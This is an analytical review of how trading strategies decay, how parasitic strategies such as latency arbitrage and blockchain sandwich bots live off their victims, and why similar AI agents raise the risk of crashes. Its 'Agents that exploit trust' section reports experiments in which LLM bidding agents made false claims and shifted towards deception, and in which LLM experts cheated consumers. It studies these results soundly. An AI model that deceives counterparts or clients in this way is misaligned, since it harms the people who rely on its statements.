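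Testing many strategies also makes it more likely that a worthless one will look good by luck. With 20 worthless strategies, the chance that at least one looks good by two standard errors is about 37 per cent, and with 100 it is 90 per cent. Investors who know this demand longer records. Farmer and Skouras double the four years to eight, because a trader has to find the pattern in past data and then convince investors with a live test.

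Capital also takes time to grow. Farmer calculates that a fund returning 25 per cent a year needs about 30 years to turn a million dollars into a billion by reinvestment alone. If outside money helps the fund double every year, it needs ten years.

Each of these steps slows down as a pattern weakens, because a smaller profit attracts capital more slowly and is harder to tell from luck. Farmer and Skouras cite an idealised betting model in which, for this reason, a market approaches efficiency extremely slowly. Progress is slowest when payoffs depend mostly on the players' own beliefs, so they suggest that patterns should last longer in speculative internet stocks than in utility companies. The difficulty of telling results from luck, which holds back new strategies, also helps old ones survive. If a strategy with a ratio of 1 stops working, investors need about four years of new results to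 be reasonably sure.

Some advantages disappear before anyone can confirm them. Suppose a strategy's ratio starts at $S$ and shrinks at a constant rate $k$ per year. The expected strength of its record is then

$$\frac{S\left(1-e^{-kt}\right)}{k\sqrt{t}}$$

standard errors, which rises to a peak of about $0.64\,S/\sqrt{k}$ and then falls as poor years dilute the good ones. For a strategy that starts at 1, the peak reaches two standard errors only if the advantage takes about seven years or more to halve.

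When the ratio is high, a strategy's performance can be distinguished from luck quickly. Farmer and Skouras mention a high-frequency market maker with a ratio close to 10, for which two weeks of trading would be enough by the formula.

### Do AI-based strategies decay faster?

*AI-Driven Alpha Decay* (2026) models traders whose AI systems learn from the same data and so make the same trades. In the model, signals fade faster as more traders adopt AI. Faster decay would leave investors less time to tell a good strategy from a lucky one. If a strategy's advantage halved every year, for example, the strategy would have to start with an annual Sharpe ratio above about 2.6 for its record ever to reach two standard errors above zero on average.

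The faster decay is a result of the model, not a measurement, and some evidence contradicts the model's assumption that AI traders converge. In *The Growth and Performance of Artificial Intelligence in Asset Management*, Chen, Sialm and Xu (2026) found that the returns of hedge funds using AI moved together less than those of other funds. They did find decay, since AI funds outperformed other funds in the early years but their advantage shrank over time. It shrank among early adopters too, so weaker funds adopting AI later cannot explain all of the decline.

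More detailed figures are available for strategies that trade on news. Lopez-Lira and Tang (2023), in *Can ChatGPT Forecast Stock Price Movements?*, asked GPT-4 whether headlines about 4,123 American companies were good or bad for the share price, then bought the stocks with good news and bet against those with bad news. All the headlines appeared after the model's training data ended, so it could not have memorized the outcomes. A ratio measured over $t$ years has a standard error of about $1/\sqrt{t}$, which gives the last column.

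| Period | Sharpe ratio | Approximate standard error |
|---|---|---|
| last quarter of 2021 | 6.54 | 2.0 |
| 2022 | 3.68 | 1.0 |
| 2023 | 2.33 | 1.0 |
| January to May 2024 | 1.22 | 1.5 |

The difference between the first and last figures is only about twice its standard error. Lopez-Lira and Tang call the link with the spread of language models suggestive, but the evidence for it is weaker still because the largest drop in the table came before OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022.

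*AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (2026) describes a similar decline over a longer record. A news strategy's ratio, measured over five-year windows, fell from peaks near 4.5 to between 2.1 and 2.5 after 2018, when language models that turn text into numbers became widely available. Using five-year windows reduces the effect of luck, but starting the comparison from the peaks exaggerates the fall.

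In *Trading with the Devil*, Zhang (2025) tested a strategy built on TimesFM, a pretrained model that forecasts series of numbers. Zhang retrained the model every week and simulated trades at one-second intervals. The strategy's ratio declined steadily from early 2023 to early 2025, with no abrupt change when the developers released TimesFM or its successor. Traders may adopt new models gradually, or something other than these models may have caused the decline.

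There is even more reason to doubt that the gains were ever real for AI-based strategies than for published ones, because a language model tested on past prices may have been trained on data that includes what happened next. Sury's *Keeping Humans in the Loop* describes research in which the best-performing trading agents lost at least half their performance when tested on periods after their training data ended. A strategy can therefore seem to decay rapidly because the test has reached events the model could not have memorized. According to the review *Artificial Intelligence in Equity and Crypto Markets* (2026), portfolios that followed AI recommendations recorded in advance have so far earned no significant abnormal return.

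Language models also make it easy to try many strategies, which increases the chance of finding some that succeed by luck. In *What survives honest evaluation?* (2026), two frontier models searched for strategies, with up to 100 candidates per search. Some of the strategies they found made money on new data, but none could be distinguished from luck after correcting for the number of attempts. A strategy deliberately given access to future data passed the same test, with a Sharpe ratio of 35, because correcting for the number of attempts cannot detect leaked data.

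An agent can also outlive its strategies by replacing them itself. *AlphaCrafter* (2026) compares three agent systems that invent stock predictors. From January 2024 to January 2026, the predictions of two of them, including AlphaCrafter, which continually updates its library of predictors, kept a correlation of about 0.02 with later returns. The correlation for the third, RD-Agent, declined. Two years is a short period, and these correlations don't measure profit after costs. An observer who counted only agents or accounts would have missed the replacement of AlphaCrafter's predictors because it happened inside a single agent.

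### How quickly operators could test agents

The wait is several years because each day of trading provides little evidence. Many AI agents do work that provides far more. Suppose one agent completes 70 per cent of its tasks correctly and another 75 per cent. If the tasks are independent, about 640 per agent are enough to separate the two success rates by two standard errors. At 300 tasks a day each, that takes just over two days. A difference of one percentage point would take about eight weeks to detect, whereas small differences between trading strategies take decades or centuries.

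Correlated tasks reduce this speed. If a change to a website breaks an agent's tool, hundreds of its tasks can fail for the same reason. Suppose the results of any two tasks on the same day have a correlation of $\rho$. Then $n$ tasks provide only as much evidence as

$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With 300 tasks and a correlation of 0.05, that is about 19, and the two-day test takes about five weeks. Even a million tasks would count as no more than 20, so beyond some point the operator can only wait for more days.

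The advice of different AI models overlaps in a similar way. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026) treats each model's advice on a stock as a mixture of an optimistic bias and a signal, both shared by all the models, and noise specific to that model. When ten models all recommend a stock, this is therefore much weaker evidence than ten independent recommendations.

Operators can recover some of the speed by giving both agents the same tasks, so that an unusually hard day affects both. This doesn't help with a fault that only one agent has. It also requires tasks that can be scored, and for many jobs the score arrives late. A sales agent may write 300 messages today, but it could take months to see whether they lead to contracts.

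A changing environment also limits how long a test can usefully run. If customers, prices or rival agents change within a month, the results of a five-week test are out of date by the time it ends. Operators may respond with shorter tests, but these give weaker evidence, so operators will more often promote an agent that was merely lucky.

### When an operator replaces the model

In markets, capital usually moves from one strategy to another gradually, as individual investors switch. Customers who choose their own AI model may behave similarly. If a tenth of those still using an old model switched each month, half would have moved after about seven months. An operator that changes the model behind every account moves all its customers in a day, whether or not the old agents were losing money.

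In August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the standard model in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o the same day. In response to complaints, it restored GPT-4o for paying customers within days. Evidently, not all of those customers would have switched by choice. Unlike an extinct species, which cannot return, a withdrawn model is easy to bring back if its owner has kept the software.

The test for whether a new strategy can invade assumes that the strategy starts small, so it is less reliable when replacement is sudden. In the earlier example, strategy A earns 0.5 per unit of capital when it is very small, nothing at a size of 1, and loses 0.25 per unit at a size of 1.5. If capital followed profits, the strategy would stop growing near a size of 1. But a model update could move a whole population of agents into it overnight and bring it to 1.5, even if a trial with a few agents had shown a healthy profit.

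Operators can avoid this with a staged release, giving the new model 1 per cent of accounts, then 10 per cent, then all of them. Each stage shows how results change as the new type becomes common, much as gradual investment does in a market. But the stages take time, and so does every comparison between agents. If a supplier releases a new model every two months and a reliable comparison takes five weeks, the operator has less than four weeks to use the result before the next release makes it out of date. Operators have even less choice when a supplier withdraws an agent, because they must replace it by a fixed date, whether or not they have tested the replacement.

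## Parasitic strategies and their hosts

The speed race between Chicago and New York stayed profitable for years because slower traders kept offering prices that faster ones could exploit. A strategy can escape the usual decay in profits if its victims keep coming back, much as a parasite lives on its host.

### A test for parasitism

Parasites and predators have the same signs in Farmer's gain matrix, but three questions help to identify a parasite:

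1. Does the host survive and keep trading?
2. Does the host receive anything in return?
3. Does the parasite need the host?

A strategy is parasitic if it would earn less without certain other traders, gives them nothing worth what they lose to it, and leaves them able and willing to keep trading. If it ruins those traders or drives them away, it is a predator. If they get something worth the price, it provides a service. If it would earn just as much without them, it is at most a competitor.

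A market maker needs customers to earn its fee, but it provides them a service by letting them trade at once instead of waiting for someone with the opposite order.

Arbitrage means buying something in one market and selling it at a higher price in another. ESMA, the European Union's securities regulator, notes in *Maximal Extractable Value* (2025) that arbitrage closes price gaps between cryptocurrency exchanges. That helps people who trade afterwards, but the trader who offered the outdated price loses money and gets nothing in return.

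Front-running means trading ahead of a known or expected order, as strategy A did in the earlier example. The victim gets a worse price and nothing in return, and the front-runner can't profit without the victim's order. By this test, the pairs traders who anticipate mutual funds are closer to parasites than to predators, since a fund can lose a little every time it rebalances and still operate for decades. But Farmer and Skouras point out in their Foresight review that the prices of similar stocks sometimes drift apart by chance, and pairs traders may then push them back to their proper values.

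A parasite can earn more in total by taking less from a host each time. Suppose a host leaves with probability $q$ after each loss of $x$ dollars. On average, it suffers $1/q$ losses before leaving, and the parasite collects $x/q$ dollars. A parasite that takes 10 dollars at a time and drives away 1% of hosts with each loss collects an average of 1,000 dollars per host, while one that takes 200 dollars and drives away half of them collects only 400. When several unrelated parasites share a host, however, one parasite's restraint mostly benefits the others, so each has the same incentive to take too much that traders have in a crowded niche.

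### Picking off outdated quotes

Suppose a market maker in London offers to sell a fund at 100.00 pounds, and a price change in Chicago makes the fund worth 100.05. Until the market maker cancels the offer, anyone can gain 5 pence by buying at 100.00, a trade known as latency arbitrage. Everybody has seen the price change, so the gain goes to whoever is fastest.

Ordinary market data show only the winner of such a race, because they omit orders that arrive too late. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"*, used the London Stock Exchange's complete message records, which include failed attempts. The records cover the 350 largest British companies over 43 trading days in 2015 and contain 2.2 billion messages. Aquilina and colleagues counted a race when at least two participants tried almost simultaneously to take or cancel offers at the same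 price, and some succeeded while others failed.

Each of the 100 largest stocks had about 537 races a day, roughly one a minute. The winner most often beat the first loser by 5 to 10 millionths of a second. Races accounted for 22 per cent of the trading in these stocks, but the average race was worth only about 2 pounds. That makes about 107,000 pounds a day for all 100 stocks.

Aquilina and colleagues estimate the sums at stake at about 60 million pounds a year in the United Kingdom and 5 billion dollars in stock markets worldwide, with a range of 2.3 to 8.4 billion dollars. The worldwide figure is much less certain because they extrapolated it from nine weeks of trading on one exchange.

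Market makers recover what they lose in races by charging everyone a wider spread, the gap between their buying and selling prices. Race profits came to about 53 pounds per million pounds traded outside races. Traders paid a little over 300 pounds per million in spreads, so ending the races would cut that cost by about 17 per cent. Aquilina and colleagues consider this amount too small for ordinary savers to worry about but important for large investors.

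The same firm can be a parasite in one trade and a host in the next. The six most active firms won 82 per cent of races, but they also provided a service by posting offers, including 42 per cent of those that fast traders picked off.

Fast trading also has benefits. One study that Farmer and Skouras cite found that a fast market maker in Dutch stocks reduced spreads by 29 per cent, and another found that fast trading helped American stock prices absorb information. A third found that fast trading made prices more volatile. Farmer and Skouras think that fast trading covers too many different strategies to be judged as a whole.

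Spreads can narrow over time and still be wider than necessary. Suppose fast market makers cut a spread by about 29 per cent, from 4.4 to 3.1 hundredths of a per cent. If the exchange then ended the races to trade first, the spread could fall by another 17 per cent, to about 2.6.

### Reordering transactions on a blockchain

A blockchain is a ledger that many computers keep jointly. Transactions wait until one of these computers adds a batch of them, called a block, to the ledger. On Ethereum, a large blockchain, anyone could watch the waiting transactions, and whoever assembled the block could choose their order. A bot that detected a large waiting purchase could pay a higher fee to buy first, then sell after the purchase had raised the price.

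*Flash Boys 2.0* (Daian, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2019) documented how widespread such bots had become. The bots outbid one another on fees to get ahead in the queue, and had taken in at least 6 million dollars from one easily measured kind of arbitrage alone. The paper introduced the term "miner extractable value" for the profit a block's assembler can extract, for instance by controlling the order of transactions.

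The practice has since spread to orders that users thought were safe. Heimbach, Solmaz and colleagues (2026), in *No Place to Hide*, searched six blockchains from July 2023 to June 2026 for bots that trade before and after a user's order, and counted their attacks on orders that had some protection against front-running.

| Blockchain | Attacks | Bots' profit after fees |
|---|---|---|
| Solana | 28.0 million | $345.2 million |
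| Tron | 38,567 | $642,542 |
| Ethereum | 30,607 | $254,566 |
| Base | 1,889 | $2,416 |
| Arbitrum and Monad | none found | none |

The average profit on Solana was about $12 per attack. The true totals may be higher, because the method leaves out bots with fewer than 100 attacks.

Most hosts stay active after being attacked. In *Sandwiched and Silent*, Mancino and Rezzoli (2025) followed about 36,000 Ethereum users after their first attack. Only 7.5 per cent made no further transaction within 60 days, and after repeated attacks the figure fell to between 1 and 2 per cent. Some of these users would have stopped anyway, so the attacks probably drove away fewer than that. Many victims were active again on the same day, which Mancino and Rezzoli take as a sign that most either never noticed the loss or accepted it as a cost of trading.

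These bots meet all three conditions for parasitism. Their hosts stay, get nothing for the loss and supply the whole profit.

### Defences and the responses to them

Traders in ordinary markets have long hidden large orders by splitting them or by using dark pools, private trading venues that don't display orders. But dark pools may take their prices from public exchanges, and fast traders can exploit any delay. An earlier study cited by Aquilina and colleagues estimated the potential profit from such delays in British dark pools at 4.2 million pounds a year. Hiding orders also affects other traders by keeping information out of prices.

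A batch auction removes nearly all the advantage of being fast. The exchange collects orders for a short interval, such as a tenth of a second, and then trades them all at one price. After news from Chicago, a market maker has until the end of the interval to withdraw an outdated offer. If the market maker is too slow, buyers must outbid one another, so it still sells at close to the new price. The estimated 17 per cent saving is for designs like this. Aquilina and colleagues note that the firms that profit from races have a strong incentive to keep the present system.

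On Ethereum, users can send orders through private channels that bypass the public queue. Mancino and Rezzoli found that 37 per cent of victims started using one within 60 days of their first attack, and the share rose to 54 per cent by the seventh. The attacks may not be the only cause, because the private share of all Ethereum transactions also rose from about 32 to 50 per cent over the same four months.

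Private channels did not fully protect orders from attack. Mancino and Rezzoli counted 2,932 attacks on private orders in two months. Heimbach and colleagues found substantially fewer, partly because gaps in the data had made some public orders look private, but they also found that attacks continued.

Solana is an example of a system that has gone through several rounds of defence. It has no official public queue and sends each order only to the next few validators, the computers that take turns assembling blocks. But until March 2024, a company called Jito let bots watch many of the waiting orders. The last column of the table gives the share of attacks that were in blocks from validators with at least 1.5 times the expected number of attacks.

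| From | Latest defence | Attacks per day | Share through these validators |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | none | 9,000 | 50% |
| March 2024 | Jito closes its feed | 28,000 | 7% |
| June 2024 | first action against suspect validators | 46,000 | 16% |
| February 2025 | second action | 26,000 | 9% |
| October 2025 | third action | 20,000 | 2% |

The defences made these validators much less important, but the attacks continued by other routes. The victims are now concentrated among the users of a few trading apps. Heimbach and colleagues cannot tell whether the apps leak orders or attract trades in obscure tokens, which are easier to exploit. The daily counts are not adjusted for how much people traded, so the defences may have helped more than the table suggests.

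Bots can also be hosts. According to ESMA, they often pay 90 per cent or more of their revenue to whoever decides the order of transactions, because so many bots compete for each opportunity. Heimbach and colleagues examined private Ethereum orders that had leaked through discarded blocks. The median attack earned one cent after fees if the order then also appeared in the public queue, compared with 37 dollars if it didn't and fewer bots could find it. Competition between bots moves money from the bots to the block's assembler, but it doesn't reimburse the user.

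Other bots are hosts because they are predictable. On Base, three accounts bought a different token about every two minutes, more than 230 times in all. Another bot apparently worked out the pattern and traded around their purchases without seeing the orders in advance, so sending them through a private channel would not have stopped it. It made only $206 before fees.

The survey *Blockchain Attacks and Defenses* (2026) notes that a defence can hide transactions, auction the right to order them, redistribute the gains or redesign the applications, and that each choice protects different people. Some Ethereum services, for example, show a user's order to bots, which bid for the right to trade after it, and the user gets part of the payment. In principle, the parasite then pays its host. But 63 per cent of the Ethereum victims appear in the records of at least one such service. Their orders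 may have leaked elsewhere, but showing an order to bots gives them a chance to misuse it.

### Agents that exploit trust

AI agents that trade can pick off quotes or anticipate orders, as other programs do. Outside markets, agents often have to rely on what others tell them, and parasites can exploit that reliance too.

In *Evolving Deception*, Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026) had agents bid for contracts in 50 simulated scenarios. Each agent had a private description of its real abilities, costs and limits. A client, played by GPT-4o, chose a winner based only on the agents' public statements. Another copy of GPT-4o compared those statements with the private descriptions. After one session, each agent reviewed what had happened and rewrote its own instructions.

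Six models from 2025 took part, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. When their instructions neither allowed nor forbade lying, the models won 2–10 per cent of contracts before the revision and 20–48 per cent after it. The share of their turns containing a false claim rose from 36–64 per cent to 48–78 per cent.

The agents made false claims in at least 84 per cent of sessions before any revision, so competition did not teach them to lie. More lying also cannot account for the whole improvement. When Ying and colleagues told agents to make their revised strategies honest, Gemini won every contract while making false claims in only about 40 per cent of its turns. Deceptive strategies did transfer better. In nine unfamiliar scenarios, Qwen won every contract with a strategy it had revised towards deception, but only 67 per cent with one it had revised towards honesty.

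Ying and colleagues call deception an evolutionarily stable strategy, meaning that once everyone uses it, a rare alternative cannot spread. Their experiment doesn't test this, because it has one round of revision and no population in which strategies could spread. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) likewise describes the change as an individual process, not selection. A proper test would place a few honest agents among many liars and run for enough rounds that clients could learn whom to trust.

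In such a test, lying might well lose its advantage as it spread. A false claim wins contracts only if clients believe bidders, and clients have reason to believe them only if enough bidders are honest. Liars are therefore parasites on honest bidders as well as on clients. Harmless flies that look like wasps face the same limit, because birds avoid the wasp pattern only while enough of the insects that have it can sting.

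The bidding simulation also ends when the client chooses, so it cannot show whether a deceived client would come back. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) studies something closer to parasitism because its agents meet repeatedly. Copies of GPT-5.1 played experts and consumers in a market where the experts knew more than the consumers, as a mechanic knows more about a car than its owner. The experts cheated widely and went unpunished, apparently because the consumers looked mostly at prices.

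The consumers overlooked the experts' incentives. A mechanic who earns 10 dollars on a small repair and 40 on a large one has a reason to recommend the large one even when the car doesn't need it, and even if both prices look low. The experts in the experiment had incentives of this kind, but consumers still entered the market readily once prices fell far enough.

The results depended heavily on the experts' goals. When those goals included fairness or the total benefit to both sides, the market worked almost as well as it could. The same model can therefore be a parasite or a useful intermediary, depending on the goals its operator gives it.

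A marketplace can also defend its customers by imposing reputation penalties on dishonest agents. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (2026) studies such penalties and reviews other experiments in which agents deceived their counterparts or exploited their trust. The penalties work only if a dishonest agent cannot easily return under a new name, but software is easy to copy and rename.

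### Copies as hosts

A parasite needs hosts it can predict and reach easily. Many copies of one agent meet both conditions, because a trick that works on one copy will probably work on the others. The parasite may also be able to rent the same model and practise on it in private, so its failures don't alert anyone.

The number of copies determines how quickly a trick pays for itself. If it costs $F$ to find and takes $g$ per day from each of $n$ copies, it breaks even after

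$$T=\frac{F}{ng}$$

days. Suppose the trick costs 50,000 dollars to find and takes 5 cents a day from each copy. With 100,000 copies, it pays for itself in 10 days. If the same 100,000 agents ran on five different models in equal numbers and each model needed its own trick, it would take 50 days. Variety can therefore protect hosts even if none of the models is any harder to fool.

Operators can repair every copy at once, a defence that no host species has. A resistant gene takes generations to spread through a population, and only about half of the Ethereum users had moved to private channels even after seven attacks. In August 2023, a software fault on Base exposed waiting orders, and one bot exploited it for 16 days until engineers fixed it. With a repair after 16 days, the trick in the example would make 30,000 dollars against a single model but lose 34,000 dollars against one model out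 of five.

Operators can also notice losses that no customer would. A loss of five cents a day is easy to miss in one account, but over 100,000 accounts it comes to 5,000 dollars a day. To find it, the operator has to compare results across accounts and know what they should have been. The operator also has to care about the loss, which is less certain when customers bear it and the operator would pay for the repair.

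Repairing a model gives every copy the same new behaviour, so the next trick that works on one copy will again work on all of them. Some weaknesses are hard to remove because they are part of what customers want. An agent that always buys the cheapest acceptable offer is useful because it is predictable, but a dishonest seller can exploit that predictability. No one can repair all copies of an openly released model at once, because each operator has to install the new version, and some may never do so.

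## Sudden failures when many agents act alike

Similar agents have the same weaknesses and are hurt by the same events. If many traders hold the same stocks and follow the same rule for limiting losses, a small fall in prices can make them all sell, which pushes prices down further. Crowding reduces returns over years, but this kind of failure can last only a week or half an hour.

### How a small loss grows

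Suppose a fund has 1 million dollars of its own and borrows 7 million to hold 8 million dollars' worth of one stock. Its leverage, the ratio of its holdings to its own money, is 8, the most its lender allows. If the price falls by 1 per cent, the fund loses 80,000 dollars. The 920,000 dollars it has left can support holdings of 7.36 million, but it still holds 7.92 million, so it must sell 560,000 dollars' worth.

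Under Farmer's price rule, with a liquidity of 100 million dollars, that sale lowers the price by another 0.56 per cent. This forces another sale, and so on. Each fall is $\kappa$ times the size of the one before, where

$$\kappa=\frac{(L-1)H}{\lambda}$$

Here $L$ is the leverage and $H$ is the total value of the stock held by all funds with this rule. An initial fall of $x$ grows to a total of $x/(1-\kappa)$, so a fall of 1 per cent becomes about 2.3 per cent.

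If an identical fund buys the same stock, $H$ doubles and $\kappa$ rises to 1.12, so each fall is larger than the last. The selling stops only when the funds run out of stock or other buyers step in. If the second fund buys an unrelated stock instead, a 1 per cent shock to either price still leads to a total fall of 2.3 per cent. A fund's own accounts look the same in both cases, so a risk manager who checks only those accounts cannot tell whether the other fund holds the same stock.

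### August 2007

In the second week of August 2007, some of the most consistently profitable hedge funds suddenly lost money. Losses reported soon afterwards ranged from 5 to 30 per cent for the month. These funds used computer models to buy hundreds of stocks and bet against hundreds of others, so a general rise or fall in the market should have had little effect on them. On 7 and 8 August, when the losses began, markets were fairly calm and other kinds of hedge funds reported no major losses.

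Because the funds keep their positions secret, Khandani and Lo (2007) simulated a simple strategy of the same kind in *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?* Each day, the strategy buys the stocks that did worse than average the day before and bets against those that did better. It lost 1.16, 2.83 and 2.86 per cent on 7, 8 and 9 August, then gained 5.92 per cent on the 10th. In the previous year, its daily returns had a standard deviation of only 0.52 per cent.

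Khandani and Lo suggest that at least one large fund had to sell quickly, perhaps because a lender demanded cash after losses on mortgage investments. Its trades moved prices against every fund with similar positions. Those funds then cut their positions to limit losses, which moved prices further. The rebound supports this account, because bad news about the companies would have had a lasting effect on their prices. Many funds had already reduced their positions, so they missed part of the recovery.

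The simulated strategy's average daily return before costs fell from 1.38 per cent in 1995 to 0.13 per cent in 2007, and Khandani and Lo argue that funds borrowed more to keep up the returns their investors expected. *WARNING* (2010) puts the three-day loss at about 25 per cent with a leverage of 8, and calculates that normally distributed returns would produce such a loss once in 6.4 billion years. That calculation relies on the strategy's past volatility and ignores how many other funds hold the same stocks. In August 1998, when the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management was collapsing, the same simulated strategy showed no sign of stress.

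The evidence is indirect, as Khandani and Lo stress. Their follow-up, *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?* (Khandani and Lo, 2011), also uses transaction records and dates the selling more precisely. Their simulations point to a short burst of selling on the morning of 1 August and a longer one on 6 August, after funds had been reducing their positions throughout July. Khandani and Lo also infer that traders who had acted as market makers withdrew their capital starting on 8 August, which would have left fewer buyers when the funds needed them.

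*Statistically validated network of portfolio overlaps and systemic risk* (2016) finds that hedge funds bought unusually similar stocks during that quarter. But the data show only what funds owned at the end of each quarter and leave out their bets against stocks, so they don't show the forced selling.

### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

On 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged and recovered in little more than half an hour. In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues studied the event in the E-mini, a widely traded futures contract on the S&P 500 index. They used regulatory records that identify the account behind every trade.

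According to the regulators' report, a mutual fund company started a program at 2:32 p.m. to sell 75,000 contracts worth 4.1 billion dollars. The program was set to sell at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High volume can mean that there are many buyers or that nervous traders are passing the same contracts back and forth, and the program would sell faster in either case.

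The traders who normally buy from sellers and resell to buyers could take on only a small part of this. Kirilenko and colleagues found that, over the four days studied, the 16 most active of them, the high-frequency traders, never held more than about 4,000 contracts combined, and the slower market makers never held more than 1,500. By 2:45, the buy orders waiting in the E-mini had fallen to less than 1 per cent of their level that morning.

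The exchange then halted trading in the contract for five seconds, and its price stopped falling. Many individual stocks and funds kept falling. More than 20,000 trades went through at prices at least 60 per cent above or below their 2:40 levels.

The cause remains in dispute. An earlier version of the paper, *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Samadi and colleagues, 2011), concluded that high-frequency traders did not trigger the crash but made it worse. The later version emphasises that they did not change how they traded when prices fell. Both findings can be true, because a trading rule that is harmless on an ordinary day can do damage in a crash. Shortly before the pause, these traders sold about 2,000 contracts as the price dropped.

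Kirilenko and colleagues also review rival accounts. The data company Nanex argued that the big seller only posted offers and waited for buyers, but Menkveld and Yueshen found that half of its orders were for immediate sale, and suspect that the usual trading link between the E-mini and a fund tracking the same index broke down. In 2015, American authorities charged a British trader, Navinder Sarao, with placing large sell orders he meant to cancel, and said this had contributed to the crash.

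The flash crash is weaker evidence than August 2007 for the danger of acting alike. It may be enough to explain it by one very large seller and a group of middlemen who all had low limits on how much they would hold, even if their strategies were otherwise quite different.

### Price spikes too fast for people

People need about a second to notice a signal and react to it. *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology* (2012), which Neil Johnson and colleagues published in revised form in 2013, examines price movements that end sooner than that. It reports 18,520 such movements in stock prices between 2006 and 2011. A movement was counted if the price changed in one direction at least ten times in a row and by more than 0.8 per cent, all within 1.5 seconds.

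Extreme events were especially frequent at durations below 650 milliseconds for crashes and 950 milliseconds for spikes. Johnson and colleagues take this as a sign that the market changes abruptly from a mix of people and machines to machines alone, with crowds of similar programs competing.

The events may be real but not result from programs reacting to one another. A single large order that buys everything on offer at ten successive prices would meet the definition, even if no other program responded to it. The data also don't identify the traders, so they cannot show whether many programs caused a spike or whether those programs followed similar rules.

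The timing of trades is also hard to establish. *To slow, or not to slow?* (2017) shows that during half a second of trading in one stock, Suncor, prices differed between exchanges and batches of trades reached the shared record late. Reporting delays may therefore have shaped some apparent sequences. Account-level records like those of Kirilenko and colleagues could resolve this. For now, the spikes show that prices can move faster than people can intervene, but little about which strategies are involved.

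### Why variety alone does not bring stability

One might expect a market with many different strategies to be safer than a market with a few. The ecologist Robert May showed in 1972 that variety by itself gives no such guarantee. May imagined a community of $S$ species in which a share $C$ of the possible pairs affect each other. The effects are random, as likely to help as to harm, with a typical strength of $\sigma$. Each species also limits its own growth, with a strength set to 1. A large community of this kind recovers from small disturbances only if

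$$\sigma\sqrt{SC}<1$$

Each species interacts with about $SC$ others. Random effects partly cancel, so their combined strength grows with the square root of their number. Once the combined strength exceeds 1, self-limitation can no longer contain a disturbance. If interactions have a strength of 0.2 and a quarter of the pairs are linked, the combined strength is 0.8 for 64 species, reaches the limit of 1 at 100, and is 1.2 for 144. Adding species brings the community closer to the limit unless the interactions also become weaker or rarer.

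The effects no longer cancel if they all point the same way. Suppose the members of every linked pair reinforce each other's movements with strength $m$, as funds do when each one's selling causes the others to sell. The condition then becomes roughly $mSC<1$. With a quarter of the pairs linked, reinforcement of 0.04 limits $S$ to 100, the same limit as random effects of 0.2.

Real markets have structure that random communities lack, and this structure can make them more or less stable. A predator and its prey affect each other in opposite directions, which damps disturbances. If the two effects within each pair have a correlation of −0.5, the limit in the example rises from 100 species to 400. Self-limitation also varies, since crowding hurts some strategies far more than others.

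May's condition also covers only small disturbances around an equilibrium, so it cannot predict how far a price will fall or what happens when a lender's limit suddenly takes effect. It is useful as a warning against judging a population's safety by the number of types in it.

### How alike are AI models' mistakes?

AI agents form a monoculture when they share a model, data or a design and so tend to err together. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) measures this for agents that bet on the answers to 50 questions. Errors by agents using the same model had an average correlation of 0.68, so ten of them were equivalent to only about 1.4 independent forecasters. Together they were right 67.6 per cent of the time and one agent alone 70.2 per cent, a difference within the margin of error.

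Models from different companies can also make similar errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. Some of the answers had probably leaked into the training data, and the measure exaggerates how similar the models' errors are. An error here is the gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, so two forecasters who know nothing and always answer 50 per cent would have a correlation of 1.

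Jo (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, argues that any such measurement depends on what one would expect from independent models, and on which models and questions are compared. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), which covers more than 350 models, gives a more telling figure. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time. On a question with four options, models that picked at random among the three wrong ones would agree a third of the time.

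For trading, the best evidence is from *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026). The study gave seven language models 64 market scenarios and removed the part of each order that the gap between price and fundamental value could explain. The unexplained parts were more strongly correlated between more capable models, while sharing a developer made no clear difference. This result is less certain than its significance levels suggest, because each model appears in six of the 21 pairs and the pairs are therefore not independent. Averaging the orders of even a very large number of models would remove only about half of the unexplained variation.

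Agreement among agents is useful when they are right. In a simulated market, Ross and colleagues substituted language-model agents for traders who bought and sold at random, and the price followed fundamental value more closely. They then gave every agent comments asserting that the displayed value was 25 to 30 per cent too high. With only language-model agents in the market, the average pricing error was five to seven times as large as with only random traders. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most capable of the three models tested, traded in the right direction 42 per cent of the time. But the comments also told the agents to trade on the lower estimate, so the test measures obedience to misleading text as well as shared reasoning.

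Chatbots already seem to steer people towards similar holdings. Carlin, Israelsen and Wazzan (2026) collected daily stock recommendations from several models and found that the models favoured large companies whose shares had been rising, mainly those with a lot of media attention. ThinkAdvisor's *Chatbots chase headlines when picking stocks, research finds* (2026) reports this pattern in ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok.

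The danger also exists inside a single firm. *The Self Driving Portfolio* (2026) describes a system of 21 agents that each build a portfolio by a different method, and warns that a shared model could turn them into "a single hidden bet". But similar holdings cause a crash only if something makes their owners sell together.

### Shared models and shared risk rules

*Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (Kohli, 2026) uses a simulation of household portfolios managed by AI agents to separate the two kinds of similarity. Each agent forms a view of 20 stocks, chooses a portfolio, checks its risk every day and trades. Half the agents reduce their holdings when volatility rises above a target, and 30 per cent of the agents halve their holdings when the client has lost more than 15 per cent.

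Kohli's returns are based on the American stock market from 1990 to 2022, and the models' market shares on chatbot usage in September 2026, when one provider had 80.5 per cent. The correlation of 0.48 between different models' views comes from Ross and colleagues. With these figures, the agents' views are as varied as those of about two independent investors, however many clients there are. Even if no provider had a significant share, the number would be only 3.5.

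Yet this concentration did not make market-wide falls worse. An agent that likes one stock usually sells another to buy it, so shared views mostly move money between stocks. They cause crowding in individual stocks. The whole market falls when agents cut all their holdings at once, and the risk rules made them do so.

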